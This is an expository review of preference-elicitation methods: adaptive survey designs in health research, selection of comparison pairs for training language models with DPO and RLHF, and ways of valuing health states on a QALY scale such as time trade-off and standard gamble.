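An adaptive design chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. The simplest kind searches for the point at which the person is indifferent between two options. The hospital might offer a patient a more successful treatment that takes up to 64 weeks longer to start. It first asks whether she would wait an extra 32 weeks. If she refuses, it tries 16, and if she accepts that, 24. Each answer halves the range, so six answers find her limit to within a week, provided she makes no mistakes. Six fixed offers at equal intervals would find it only to within about nine weeks.

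*Uncovering patients’ preferences for brand among essential classes of coronary heart disease* (Elmongui, Abu-Sheasha and colleagues, 2024) used a looser version in interviews with 149 heart patients in Alexandria, Egypt, who were dissatisfied with at least one of their free generic medicines. Each patient chose ten times between their current medicines and two other sets, in which some medicines were branded and cost extra. If a patient chose the cheapest set, the interviewer lowered the prices of the others until the patient switched. If the patient chose the most expensive, the interviewer asked for the highest price they would pay.

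This doubled the number of recorded choices to 2,980, although a second answer that depends on the first adds less information than an independent one. Elmongui and colleagues estimated that patients would pay 128 Egyptian pounds for the branded version of one class of heart drug (95% confidence interval 93 to 213). The study had no comparison group with fixed prices, so it cannot show how much precision the bargaining added.

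Sequential Bayesian designs extend the idea to many attributes. The software starts with an estimate of the person's weights and of how uncertain each one is. After every answer it updates both, and then it looks for the pair of options that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the Stanford slides, the gain from a question under the D-criterion is

log(1 + p(1 − p) x′Σx)

where Σ is the matrix of current uncertainty. Suppose the weight on success has a variance of 1, the weight on waiting has a variance of 0.25, and p is one half. A question that changes success by one unit gains 0.22, and a question that changes waiting by one unit gains 0.06, so the software asks about success. The variance of that weight then falls to about 0.8, which makes the next question about success less valuable. After about a dozen of them, waiting becomes equally worth asking about.

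A question with an even chance of either answer is useful when the person would answer without hesitation and the researcher just doesn't know her values yet. It isn't useful when the person herself is torn and might answer differently tomorrow. The Stanford slides give a formula that separates the two cases. It takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew the person's values exactly. Suppose half of all patients would choose A with 95% probability and the other half would choose B with 95% probability. One answer from a new patient then gives about 0.7 bits of information about which kind of patient she is. If every patient is equally torn between A and B, the answer gives none.

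The evidence for sequential designs in health is thin. Marcel Jonker told the 2018 symposium that in his simulations they were about 25% more efficient for each individual than Bayesian efficient designs, and about 40% more efficient than nearly orthogonal ones. If those gains carry over to real respondents, the same precision would take about 20% and 29% fewer answers, respectively. He also ran a real survey, but the symposium summary doesn't give its sample size. It describes the designs as promising for very small samples, but also "assumption laden" and not well established.

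### Skipping questions by logic

PAPRIKA (Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives) reduces the number of questions by inferring some answers from others. Each question shows two options that differ in two attributes, one better on the first and the other better on the second. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the software infers that she prefers A to C and skips that question. It continues until she has answered every question of this kind or her answer can be inferred, and then calculates weights that fit her answers.

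Sullivan, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *A new tool for creating personal and social EQ-5D-5L value sets*, tried PAPRIKA on 5,112 New Zealanders. The EQ-5D-5L is a standard questionnaire that describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each at one of five levels, which makes 3,125 possible health states. The software ranked all 3,125 states for each person. To keep the number of questions down, the questions covered only the best, middle and worst levels, and the software estimated the other two by drawing a smooth curve through those three.

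The researchers based the national values on only 2,468 of the participants. Reasons for exclusion included answering implausibly fast and changing an answer when the software repeated one of two questions. Those two questions were meant to be the easiest to answer consistently, because the software had picked them from the person's strongest preferences. Dropping more than half the sample offsets much of what an efficient design saves. It may also change whose values the survey measures, as the exclusions in Sichuan did.

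Sullivan, McCarty and colleagues (2024), in *Creating an SF-6Dv2 social value set for New Zealand*, applied PAPRIKA to a questionnaire with 18,750 health states and kept data from 2,985 of 5,096 people. In their simulations, a person needed an average of 34 questions, down from 65. But the reduction came from leaving out implausible states and estimating the intermediate levels, which a fixed design could also do. Neither study compared PAPRIKA with a fixed design, and two researchers who worked on both studies have ownership interests in the company that makes the software.

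### Asking for the weights directly

The online elicitation of personal utility functions (OPUF) mostly gives up on choices. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, divide the task into parts, and each person's earlier answers shape some of the later questions:

1. The respondent marks how much health a person with slight, moderate or severe problems has left, on a scale from 100% (no problems) to 0% (extreme problems).
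2. She ranks the five dimensions by which extreme problem she would least like to have.
3. The dimension she ranked first gets 100 points, and she gives points to the other four in comparison.
4. The software combines these answers into a value for every health state. It then asks up to six questions to find the state she considers as bad as being dead, which puts her values on the scale that health economists use to compare treatments.

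Suppose a respondent gives mobility 100 points, pain 80, anxiety 70, self-care 60 and usual activities 45. Mobility has 100 of the 355 points, or 28%. If she also says that a person with moderate problems has half their health left, then moderate mobility problems account for half of that 28%, or 14% of the distance from her best state to her worst. OPUF gets these values from a handful of ratings, while a choice experiment would have to infer them from many answers.

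Fifty people in the UK completed the survey in about seven minutes on average. Schneider and colleagues also showed each of them three ordinary choices between health states, and the personal values correctly predicted 120 of the 150 answers, or 80%. Accuracy rose from 74% for the hardest choices to 90% for the easiest. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues repeated the exercise with 874 people in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (2024) and correctly predicted 78% of the answers. They cite earlier work suggesting that a conventional survey needs about 1,000 people to estimate average values for this questionnaire.

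The figures of 1,000 and 50 people don't measure the same thing, so the difference between them can't be read as a saving. Fifty volunteers from an online panel cannot represent a country, however much each of them reveals. Being unable to walk reduced value by 0.344 on average (95% interval 0.316 to 0.437), and no survey method can remove the part of that uncertainty that comes from differences between people. The case for OPUF is stronger where respondents are scarce. Schneider, Blankart and Brazier (2024), in *Using the online elicitation of personal utility functions approach*, used it with 122 German patients who had rheumatic diseases.

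The method is also useful for studying disagreement. In the survey of 874 people, preferences varied greatly, but characteristics such as age, sex and income explained little of the variation. If the same holds elsewhere, a researcher who reports separate averages for men and women, or for young and old, will miss most of the disagreement.

In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) gave 220 Germans the same nine-dimension survey twice, two weeks apart. Only 42% ranked the same dimension first both times, which also affects later answers because people rate every other dimension against the first. The number that places each person's values on the common scale was even less stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Yet the group's average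 values were similar both times. A small OPUF survey can therefore give stable averages, but a decision about an individual should not rest on that person's ratings from a single day.

Some people also find the ratings hard to understand. In *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), 14 of the 20 people who first tried the survey gave illogical answers, such as rating severe problems as better than moderate ones, even with interviewers present. Such answers became much rarer after the researchers changed the wording and retrained the interviewers. In the main survey of 61 people, interviews took 11 minutes on average, and about half of the respondents needed more than minimal help. The method needs few respondents, but the need for interviewers may offset some of the saving.

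### How adaptive questions go wrong

The starting point can influence the answer. If the hospital opens with an offer of 32 extra weeks, a patient with no firm view may take this as a hint about what is reasonable. In an early version of OPUF, Schneider and colleagues preset the sliders for slight, moderate and severe problems to 75%, 50% and 25%, and about half of the 50 people who tried it left the moderate level at 50%. The researchers then removed the preset values. A search for indifference always needs an opening offer, but researchers can randomize that offer across people to measure its effect.

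Mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose the patient's real limit is 20 extra weeks, but she misreads the first question and accepts 32. The search then covers only 32 to 64 weeks, so it ends at about 32 even if she answers every later question correctly. If she makes mistakes 10% of the time, she has a 47% chance of making at least one in six questions. Late mistakes do little harm because the range is already narrow, so the first offer is the most useful one to repeat.

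PAPRIKA has a similar weakness. If a person chooses A over B and B over C, the software treats it as certain that she prefers A to C. But if each choice has a 90% chance of reflecting her real preference, both do so only 81% of the time. A sequential Bayesian design handles errors better because it treats every answer as possibly wrong and uses later answers to correct its estimate. If its assumptions about errors are badly off, though, it will be overconfident and choose poor questions.

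Answers to adaptive questions are also harder to combine across people. Suppose half of all patients accept 32 extra weeks, and the hospital then offers only those patients 48 weeks. If 60% of them accept, a simple count puts the share of patients who would wait 48 weeks at 60%, but the true share is 30%. A statistical model can correct for this if it includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions and describes people's preferences correctly, so an analyst who receives only the final comparisons cannot make the correction.

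Personal values are also hard to average because some people use much more of the scale than others. In the OPUF survey of 50 people, the value of the worst health state ranged from 0.7 to −3.2, where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The distance between full health and the worst state is 14 times as large for the person at −3.2 as for the person at 0.7, and so is that person's influence on the group's average. Moolla and colleagues faced the same problem in South Africa, where the average value of the worst state was −1.6. When they raised every value below −1 to −1, a common practice, the average became 0.05, slightly better than being dead.

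In Jonker's simulations, a few adaptive questions at the end of the survey achieved most of the gain in efficiency. A researcher can therefore ask fixed questions first and adapt only the last few. This makes people's answers easier to compare and prevents a single early mistake from determining the rest of the questions.

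## Does careful selection of comparisons save labels when training language models?

Careful selection can save labels, but some selection rules do worse than picking pairs at random. The studies disagree partly because they select pairs for different purposes. Most use simulated judgments, so it is hard to know how the savings would carry over to human judgments.

A developer cannot easily write two chatbot answers that differ in exactly one attribute. But a language model can very cheaply write sixteen answers to a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. The developer can pay a person to judge only the most useful pair. Researchers call this active preference learning.

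### Answers as lists of numbers

To choose pairs by optimal design, a researcher takes each answer's features from the last hidden layer of a language model and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. The difference between two answers' features, z, corresponds to the difference between two treatments' attributes. As in an adaptive survey, a D-optimal rule picks the pair that should most increase the determinant of H, the information matrix from the labels collected so far.

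This suits a survey with six attributes better than a deep network, because the determinant stays at zero until there are at least as many labels as features. Even GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, has 1,280 features, according to Liu and colleagues. Researchers get round this by adding a small constant to H's diagonal, which amounts to assuming that every weight is probably close to zero. With few labels, the choice of pairs then depends more on how the model scales its features than on the raters' answers.

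Like a survey designer, the researcher has to estimate p, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer, before she knows the weights. The reward may not be a weighted sum of the features, and the features change if she trains the whole network. Some experiments keep the features fixed by training only the final layer.

An ensemble can replace the weighted sum. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) puts 100 small networks on top of the same features and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. But because the networks share features, their predictions cannot differ over anything those features leave out. Other researchers use the language model itself as the reward model when they select pairs, though *CoAct* (2026) warns that this may work less well for complex reasoning.

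Questions also have to go out in batches, because retraining a model after every label is impractical. A careless rule could fill a batch with pairs that all reveal the same thing. The researcher can prevent this by updating H each time she adds a pair to the batch, which is possible because z is known before the label arrives. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a greedy method of this kind and prove guarantees for it, but they assume that the reward is linear in known features.

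### Selecting for what?

Papers on active preference learning often mix four goals, and a rule for selecting comparisons that suits one goal can fail at another. The first goal is to train an accurate reward model, which should rank any two answers correctly. The second is to train a good chatbot, which requires correct rankings only among answers the chatbot might plausibly give. The third and fourth are to choose which prompts to ask about and which people to ask.

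*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many rules on the first two goals. Thirty open-weight models wrote answers to about 60,000 prompts, and most of the rules picked one pair per prompt for a large language model to judge. The researchers used the judged pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter chatbot by DPO and, separately, a reward model from the same starting point. The table shows gains over that starting point in percentage points. The researchers treat as noise any difference below 0.8 points for the chatbot or 2 points for the reward model.

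| How the rule picks a pair | Chatbot's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that could each be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's answer against a small model's (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Picking the most uncertain pairs produced a worse chatbot than picking at random, although the reward model was about as good. DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot and the worst reward model. It used no labels, because it assumes that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gives better answers than one with 0.6 billion. Its lead came mostly from one of the four benchmarks, and it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

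With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DeltaUCB, DPO produced a better chatbot than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset. Melikidze and colleagues think that a pair with a large gap in quality gives DPO a clearer signal than a pair of similarly good answers, where the comparison is mostly noise.

That may explain why studies appear to disagree about double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward models at random and picks the best answer under each. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reported that this method reached high performance with far fewer queries than random sampling. The method is a sensible way to search for the best answer, but it tends to compare two strong answers, and the chatbot in the later study learned very little from such pairs.

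Fewer researchers choose which annotators to ask. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Liu, Shi and Sun use the D-criterion to choose conversations and annotators together. When two answers are close in value, the information from a comparison grows with the square of the scale parameter, which measures the rater's consistency. A rater who is twice as consistent about medicine can therefore be worth up to four times the fee on a medical question. In their experiments, joint selection beat choosing only the conversations, only the annotators, or neither. The method needs care on contested questions, because a rater with unusual values can look like one who makes mistakes.

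### Settling which answer is better

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that D-optimal design wastes labels when the goal is a reward model that identifies the better answer in every pair, because it measures some rewards more precisely than necessary. Suppose the first answer's estimated reward exceeds the second's by 2.0 ± 1.5 in pair A and by 0.2 ± 0.6 in pair B. A rule that only reduces uncertainty would select pair A for labeling, because its margin of error is larger. But the first answer in A is better even at the low end of its range, 0.5, while the range for B runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so either answer in B could be better.

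Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and selects the pair with the largest result. This gives −0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so the next question is about B. After each answer or batch of answers, the researcher estimates the weights again and repeats the calculation.

The saving can be large in theory. For example, 99 of 100 unrelated pairs might differ by 1 unit of reward and the last by only 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that keeps the uncertainty about all the pairs equal needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one needs. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. But about half of those labels go to the hardest pair, where choosing the wrong answer loses only a tenth as much reward as it does in the other pairs. A developer who cares mainly about the final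 chatbot might prefer to leave that pair unsettled.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic HH, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. They trained only a final layer on top of a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and revealed the existing human labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, training on the comparisons their rule selected predicted held-out choices better than using random selection, D-optimal design or three other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled. A rule that always picked the comparison with predicted odds closest to even started slowly and caught up.

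Zhao and Jun also had the reward models pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the picks, and their average ratings were higher for the greedy rule than for any of the five alternatives, though some differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun did not train a chatbot, and they leave open how much a better reward model of this kind would improve one. Because the labels already existed, the experiment could not show how people cope with a series of comparisons that are unusually hard to decide.

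### Aiming at the final model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, link the choice of pairs to the model that DPO eventually produces. They choose pairs to minimise

tr(I Σ⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each of the model's parameters, and I measures how strongly each parameter affects what the model writes. Under their assumptions, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. They also prove that no other way of using the same labels can do better by more than a constant factor.

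Suppose a model has two parameters, whose entries in I are 9 and 1, and each question gives information about only one of them. The D-criterion would divide the questions equally, which gives a trace of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. If the researcher instead asks three quarters of the questions about the more influential parameter, the trace is 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16. She then needs 20% fewer labels to reach the same performance.

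Both matrices depend on the ideal finished model, which nobody has yet. Han and colleagues substitute the starting model, because the KL penalty keeps the two close. The developer can therefore choose every pair before anyone labels anything, which suits a contract with a data vendor. But Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so a pair can count as informative even if everybody would judge it the same way.

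In one experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write film reviews from 175 labels, which came from a sentiment classifier instead of a person. Using the criterion to pick 175 of 1,000 prompts gave a better balance between reward and KL penalty than taking the first 175. Using it to pick one pair from eight answers to each prompt also worked better than taking an arbitrary pair. In another experiment, Pythia-2.8B trained on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 human-labelled pairs in Anthropic HH. GPT-4.1 compared Pythia's replies with the ones people had preferred in the dataset, and Pythia's replies won more often when the criterion had chosen the training pairs.

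A team that can collect only a few hundred expert judgments learns little from either result. The small-budget experiment used a task that a classifier can judge, and the experiment on a realistic task used more than 80,000 labels. Han and colleagues also compared the methods at equal budgets, so the number of labels saved is unclear.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

The largest saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A Gemma model with nine billion parameters writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each possible pair a rater would prefer. The researchers then ask about the pair for which the predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, this rule ranked the pair "positive" and "Neutral" highest and the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" lowest.

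This rule penalizes lopsided pairs more than the D-criterion does. For small uncertainties, the variance of the predicted choice is roughly (p(1 − p))² times the uncertainty about the difference in reward, and the gain under the D-criterion is roughly p(1 − p) times that uncertainty. Changing the predicted split from even to 92 to 8 therefore cuts a pair's priority by a factor of about 11 under the variance rule and 3.4 under the D-criterion.

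With fewer than 20,000 labels, Asghari and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Part of the saving came from changes other than selection. The researchers updated the chatbot after every 64 labels and asked about its latest answers, whereas in the ordinary version every label concerned answers from the starting model. They also made a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing partway through. A version with these improvements but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF. The paper's projection of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

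The rater in these experiments was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback. Its choices were random, with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning method also assumes. The same reward model scored the finished chatbots. People misread, get tired and disagree with one another, so the saving in labels could be much smaller with human raters.

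### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from carefully selecting comparisons. The study used online DPO, in which the model in training writes new answers, a judge compares some of them, and the model learns from the results before writing more. The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

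Their selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's answers are least predictable. It then picks the pairs of answers to these prompts whose rewards, as implied by DPO, differ most.

Oh and colleagues measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model. They tested 27 combinations of model, task and judge, averaging each over three runs. Random pairs gave the higher win rate in 17 combinations and selected pairs in 10. When GPT-5 judged a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with selected pairs, so selection left the model no better than it started. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a smaller Qwen model reached 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. Selection also took longer, at 181 seconds per cycle of labelling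 and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

A model could reach a high win rate even when training had seriously damaged it. In one example, the average length of Gemma-2B's answers fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to Beaver, a reward model for safety, rose above 70%. Selection sometimes prevented such collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge, and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa, a weak reward model. With selected pairs, its average accuracy changed by less than half a point with either judge.

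These averages cover only three runs each, and the spread in the Beaver results is about what a single collapsed run would produce. Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern when trained on general instructions with DeBERTa. Its accuracy fell 9.4 points with selected pairs and rose 1.1 with random ones. A developer could not rely on selection to prevent collapse, and checking benchmark scores during training would catch it with fewer resources.

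The study is good evidence against this rule, but much weaker evidence against selection in general. Oh and colleagues point out that they tried only one rule, and that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently. The rule also does not maximise Fisher information. Entropy measures how much the model's answers vary, which is different from uncertainty about what people prefer. A request for a poem has many possible answers even if the developer knows exactly which poems people like. A large margin means that the model already strongly favours one answer, so p is close to 0 or 1 and the label should reveal little. At the start of training, the model has not yet moved away from its starting point, so every implied reward is zero and the margin is meaningless.

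Yet DeltaUCB also selects for large gaps, and it easily beat random choice. It uses a separate reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and it chooses among answers from thirty models of very different quality. The candidates in Oh and colleagues' experiments all came from the model being trained, so they were probably much more alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already so relevant to its training that a random pair is hard to improve on. But Asghari and colleagues also chose among one model's own answers and found a benefit. They too used a separate reward model, and the versions they tried without one were not competitive.

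### What an expert's answer costs

Even if a better rule did save labels, the savings would have to cover the extra computing. The 172 additional seconds per cycle would cost about 19 cents on an Nvidia H200, the chip Oh and colleagues used for their timings, if it rents for $4 an hour. If each cycle yields 64 labels, the batch size in their experiments, selection adds about 0.3 cents to each label. Selection saves money when it cuts the number of labels by a fraction greater than s/(c + s), where s is the computing cost per label and c is the price of a label. The table uses an assumed price for an AI judge and the hourly rates from the earlier comparison of raters and specialists.

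| Who gives the label | Price of a label | Cut in labels needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.001 | 75% |
| Rater, one minute at $15 an hour | $0.25 | 1.2% |
| Specialist, twenty minutes at $100 an hour | $33 | 0.01% |

Even if each cycle yielded only one label, selecting comparisons for a specialist would break even once it saved 0.6% of the labels. The twentyfold slowdown is therefore a good reason to choose comparisons at random if an AI judge labels them, but not if a specialist does.

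It is uncertain whether any selection rule reduces the number of labels needed from experts. Zhao and Jun reused old human labels, as Han and colleagues did in their larger experiment, while the studies by Asghari, Melikidze and Oh used AI judges. The estimates that guide selection are also least reliable when there are only a few hundred labels. And the selected comparisons may take longer to judge. If a specialist needs thirty minutes for a close comparison and twenty for an ordinary one, selection must cut the number of labels by more than a third to save money.

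## How do health economists put values on a common scale?

A well-chosen comparison shows which of two options is better, but a health service with a limited budget also needs to know how much better. Suppose it can either cure 200 people of mild pain for five years or, for the same money, reduce severe pain to mild pain for 50 people over the same period. No pain is better than mild pain, and mild pain is better than severe pain, but this ranking doesn't settle how to spend the money. If a year without pain is worth 1 and a year of mild pain 0.9, the first option gains 200 × 5 × 0.1 = 100 units. The second gains 50 units if a year of severe pain is worth 0.7, and 150 if it is worth 0.3.

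Health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) as a common unit. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0, so two years at 0.5 count the same as one year in full health. A health service can therefore compare a drug that prolongs life with one that only relieves symptoms. According to *An overview of the time trade-off method*, a critical review by Lugnér and Krabbe (2020), the idea dates from the early 1970s, when Fanshel and Bush called the units "function years".

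The exact values affect spending. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service should pay for, and it has long used values from surveys in the 1990s. Researchers used newer values to recalculate the cost-effectiveness estimates behind 39 of its past decisions. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes the impact as "substantial—and uneven".

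### Marking a point on a line

The simplest way to get such values is a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark how good a health state is. The EQ-5D questionnaire includes one for people's own health, running from 0 for the worst health they can imagine to 100 for the best (*Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*). Researchers can use the same line for imagined states, but they must also ask people where to place being dead. If a respondent puts full health at 100, being dead at 10 and another state at 73, that state's value is (73 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 0.7.

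This calculation assumes nothing about time or risk, but it assumes that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in value. There is little reason to expect this, because a respondent gives up nothing by moving her mark from 73 to 83.

Rating scales are also biased because people tend to avoid the ends. If a rash really lowers health by 3 points out of 100 but respondents hesitate to rate any illness above 90, the rash appears to lower health by at least 10 points. For a million people with the rash, that would overstate the loss by about 70,000 QALYs a year.

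People also spread their marks along the line, even when the states are similar. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that a rating is a compromise between an item's position in the range shown and its rank among the other items. Suppose a state lies 80% of the way from the worst state shown to the best, and that range and rank count equally. If it is the second best of five, its rank puts it at 75%, so its rating is 77.5. If it is the fourth best of five, with the same best and worst states, its rank puts it at 25% and its rating falls to 52.5. Researchers can randomise which states people see together, so that no state always has the same neighbours, but respondents will still exaggerate small differences.

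### Giving up years of life

The time trade-off (TTO) measures the value of a health state by how many years of life people would give up for better health. An interviewer asks a respondent to compare ten years in that state, followed by death, with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If this happens at seven years, the state is worth 7/10 = 0.7.

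Dividing seven by ten assumes that people value every future year equally. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, give the more general formula

value of the state = L(7)/L(10)

where L(T) is the value of living T years in full health. If the respondent discounts future years at 5% a year, L(7)/L(10) is 0.75, because the three years she gives up are distant and matter less to her. Loss aversion works in the other direction. Someone who feels a lost year twice as strongly as a gained one will be reluctant to give up years, so her answer of seven makes the state look better than she thinks it is. In their model, her state is worth 0.54 without discounting and 0.60 with it. Lipman and colleagues measured both tendencies in 150 Dutch adults. Correcting for them generally lowered the values, and when respondents had a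 chance to adjust their own answers, they tended to lower them too.

TTO also assumes that a person who would accept seven healthy years instead of ten in poor health would accept fourteen instead of twenty. Lugnér and Krabbe report mixed evidence for this. They also report that answers depend on which other states people value in the same session, a weakness TTO shares with rating scales. In a survey for England, respondents were more likely to give a value of exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 than anything in between, which suggests that many answers are rough. The task is hard enough to need a trained interviewer, and interviewers who explain it differently get different values.

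### Accepting a risk of death

The standard gamble (SG) uses risk instead of time. The respondent chooses between staying in a health state for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill her at once. The researcher varies the risk of death until the respondent has no preference. If she would accept a risk of up to 20%, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the health state is also worth 0.8.

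The method comes from expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, but real people may not do this. If the respondent treats a 20% risk of death like a 30% risk, the gamble is worth 0.7 to her, so 0.8 is too high for her state. Many people also find probabilities hard to think about. Partly for this reason, George Torrance and colleagues developed TTO in the early 1970s as an easier substitute. They expected it to give the same values, but researchers still disagree about whether it does.

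### States worse than death

Some respondents would rather die immediately than live for ten years in severe pain and unable to wash or dress themselves. For them, no number of healthy years is small enough to match such a life, so ordinary TTO cannot value it.

In the UK survey of the 1990s, interviewers asked these respondents to imagine t years in the bad state and then full health for the rest of the ten years. They varied t until this life seemed no better or worse than immediate death. The QALYs must then add up to zero, so the value of the state is 1 − 10/t. If t is four years, the value is −1.5. The shortest period offered was three months, which gives a value of −39, so one such answer could cancel out the answers of 39 people who thought the state as good as full health.

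Newer surveys use lead-time TTO, which puts ten healthy years before ten years in the bad state. If a respondent thinks this twenty-year life is only as good as six healthy years, she would give up four healthy years to avoid the bad state, and its value is (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, because she has only ten healthy years to give up. Someone who would give up more also gets −1.

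Composite TTO combines ordinary TTO for states better than death with the lead-time version for states worse than death. The two tasks cover different periods of life, so discounting affects them differently. Lugnér and Krabbe note that composite TTO has barely distinguished among states worse than death. They also question whether death belongs on a scale of health, because some respondents cannot conceive of being dead and others have religious beliefs about it.

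Composite TTO nevertheless produced the values that NICE now recommends. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) used it to value 102 of the questionnaire's 3,125 health states, then estimated the rest with a statistical model based on the severity of problems on each of the five dimensions. The sample was 1,200 adults, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, and the worst state was valued at −0.567. In August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would adopt these values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

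### Anchoring choices

TTO interviews are slow and expensive, while people can answer a discrete choice experiment online without help. But ordinary choices between health states only give values relative to one another. They might show that severe pain is twice as bad as severe anxiety, but not whether a life with both is better than death.

One solution is to make the length of life an attribute. A respondent might choose between ten years with severe pain and six years in full health. The researcher assumes that the value of a life is its length multiplied by its quality, so zero years in any state are worth the same as being dead. Suppose each year in full health adds 0.30 to the estimated value of an option, and severe pain takes 0.12 off each year. A year with severe pain is then worth 1 − 0.12/0.30 = 0.6 of a year in full health. The scale parameter cancels in this ratio, as it does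 in willingness to pay.

Such questions often include a third option, either immediate death or a shorter life in full health. Yu et al. (2025) compared these two versions in interviews with 942 people in Peru and 988 in Denmark. Each person answered twelve questions, first choosing between two lives in imperfect health and then comparing one of those lives with the third option. The researchers also tried two ways of constructing the questions, so the ends of each range in the table are the results from two groups of about 220 to 260 people.

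| Country | Third option | Value of the worst state | States worse than death | Estimated discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Immediate death | −0.81 to −0.59 | 6% to 11% | 80% to 117% |
| Peru | Full health | −1.37 to −1.04 | 19% to 27% | 15% to 25% |
| Denmark | Immediate death | −0.80 to −0.71 | 15% to 22% | 27% to 28% |
| Denmark | Full health | −0.91 to −0.85 | 21% to 29% | 1% to 9% |

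The choice of third option had little effect on the values of mild states, but severe states got lower values when the third option was full health. The choice also changed how much people seemed to discount the future. At a rate of 117%, a healthy year is worth less than a third as much as the year before it, and people planning their lives are unlikely to discount that steeply. Yu et al. therefore prefer the version with full health, but they warn that the groups were small and that the Peruvian data had quality problems. In Peru, the method of valuation made an even larger difference. A state with slight problems on all five dimensions has a published value of 0.44, based on TTO, but its value was above 0.8 in all four versions of the choice experiment.

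Another solution is a hybrid model, which fits a single set of weights to TTO answers and ordinary choices together. The TTO answers set the scale, which choices alone cannot determine. The model assumes that the weights behind people's choices equal their TTO weights multiplied by a constant, k. Suppose severe pain lowers TTO values by 0.3 and severe anxiety lowers them by 0.2, while the weights estimated from choices are 1.5 and 1.0. Then k is 5, and the researcher can divide any other choice weight by 5 to put it on the TTO scale. But if the choice weights had been 1.5 for both problems, no value of k would fit, and the model would produce a compromise that matches neither set of answers.

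An earlier set of values for England came from a hybrid model based on 996 respondents. In that set, the worst state has a value of −0.285, compared with −0.567 in the new UK set. Curing somebody of that state for a year therefore gains 1.285 QALYs under the first set and 1.567 under the second, or 22% more. The hybrid method may not explain the difference, since the two studies also used different samples and modelled the TTO answers differently.

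### Asking who is healthier

The closest match in health research to a reward model comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It measures losses in disability-adjusted life years, calculated by multiplying the years people live with an illness by a disability weight and adding the years they lose by dying early. The weights range from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death, the reverse of QALY values. A small group of health professionals set the weights in the 1990s. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the public instead (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012).

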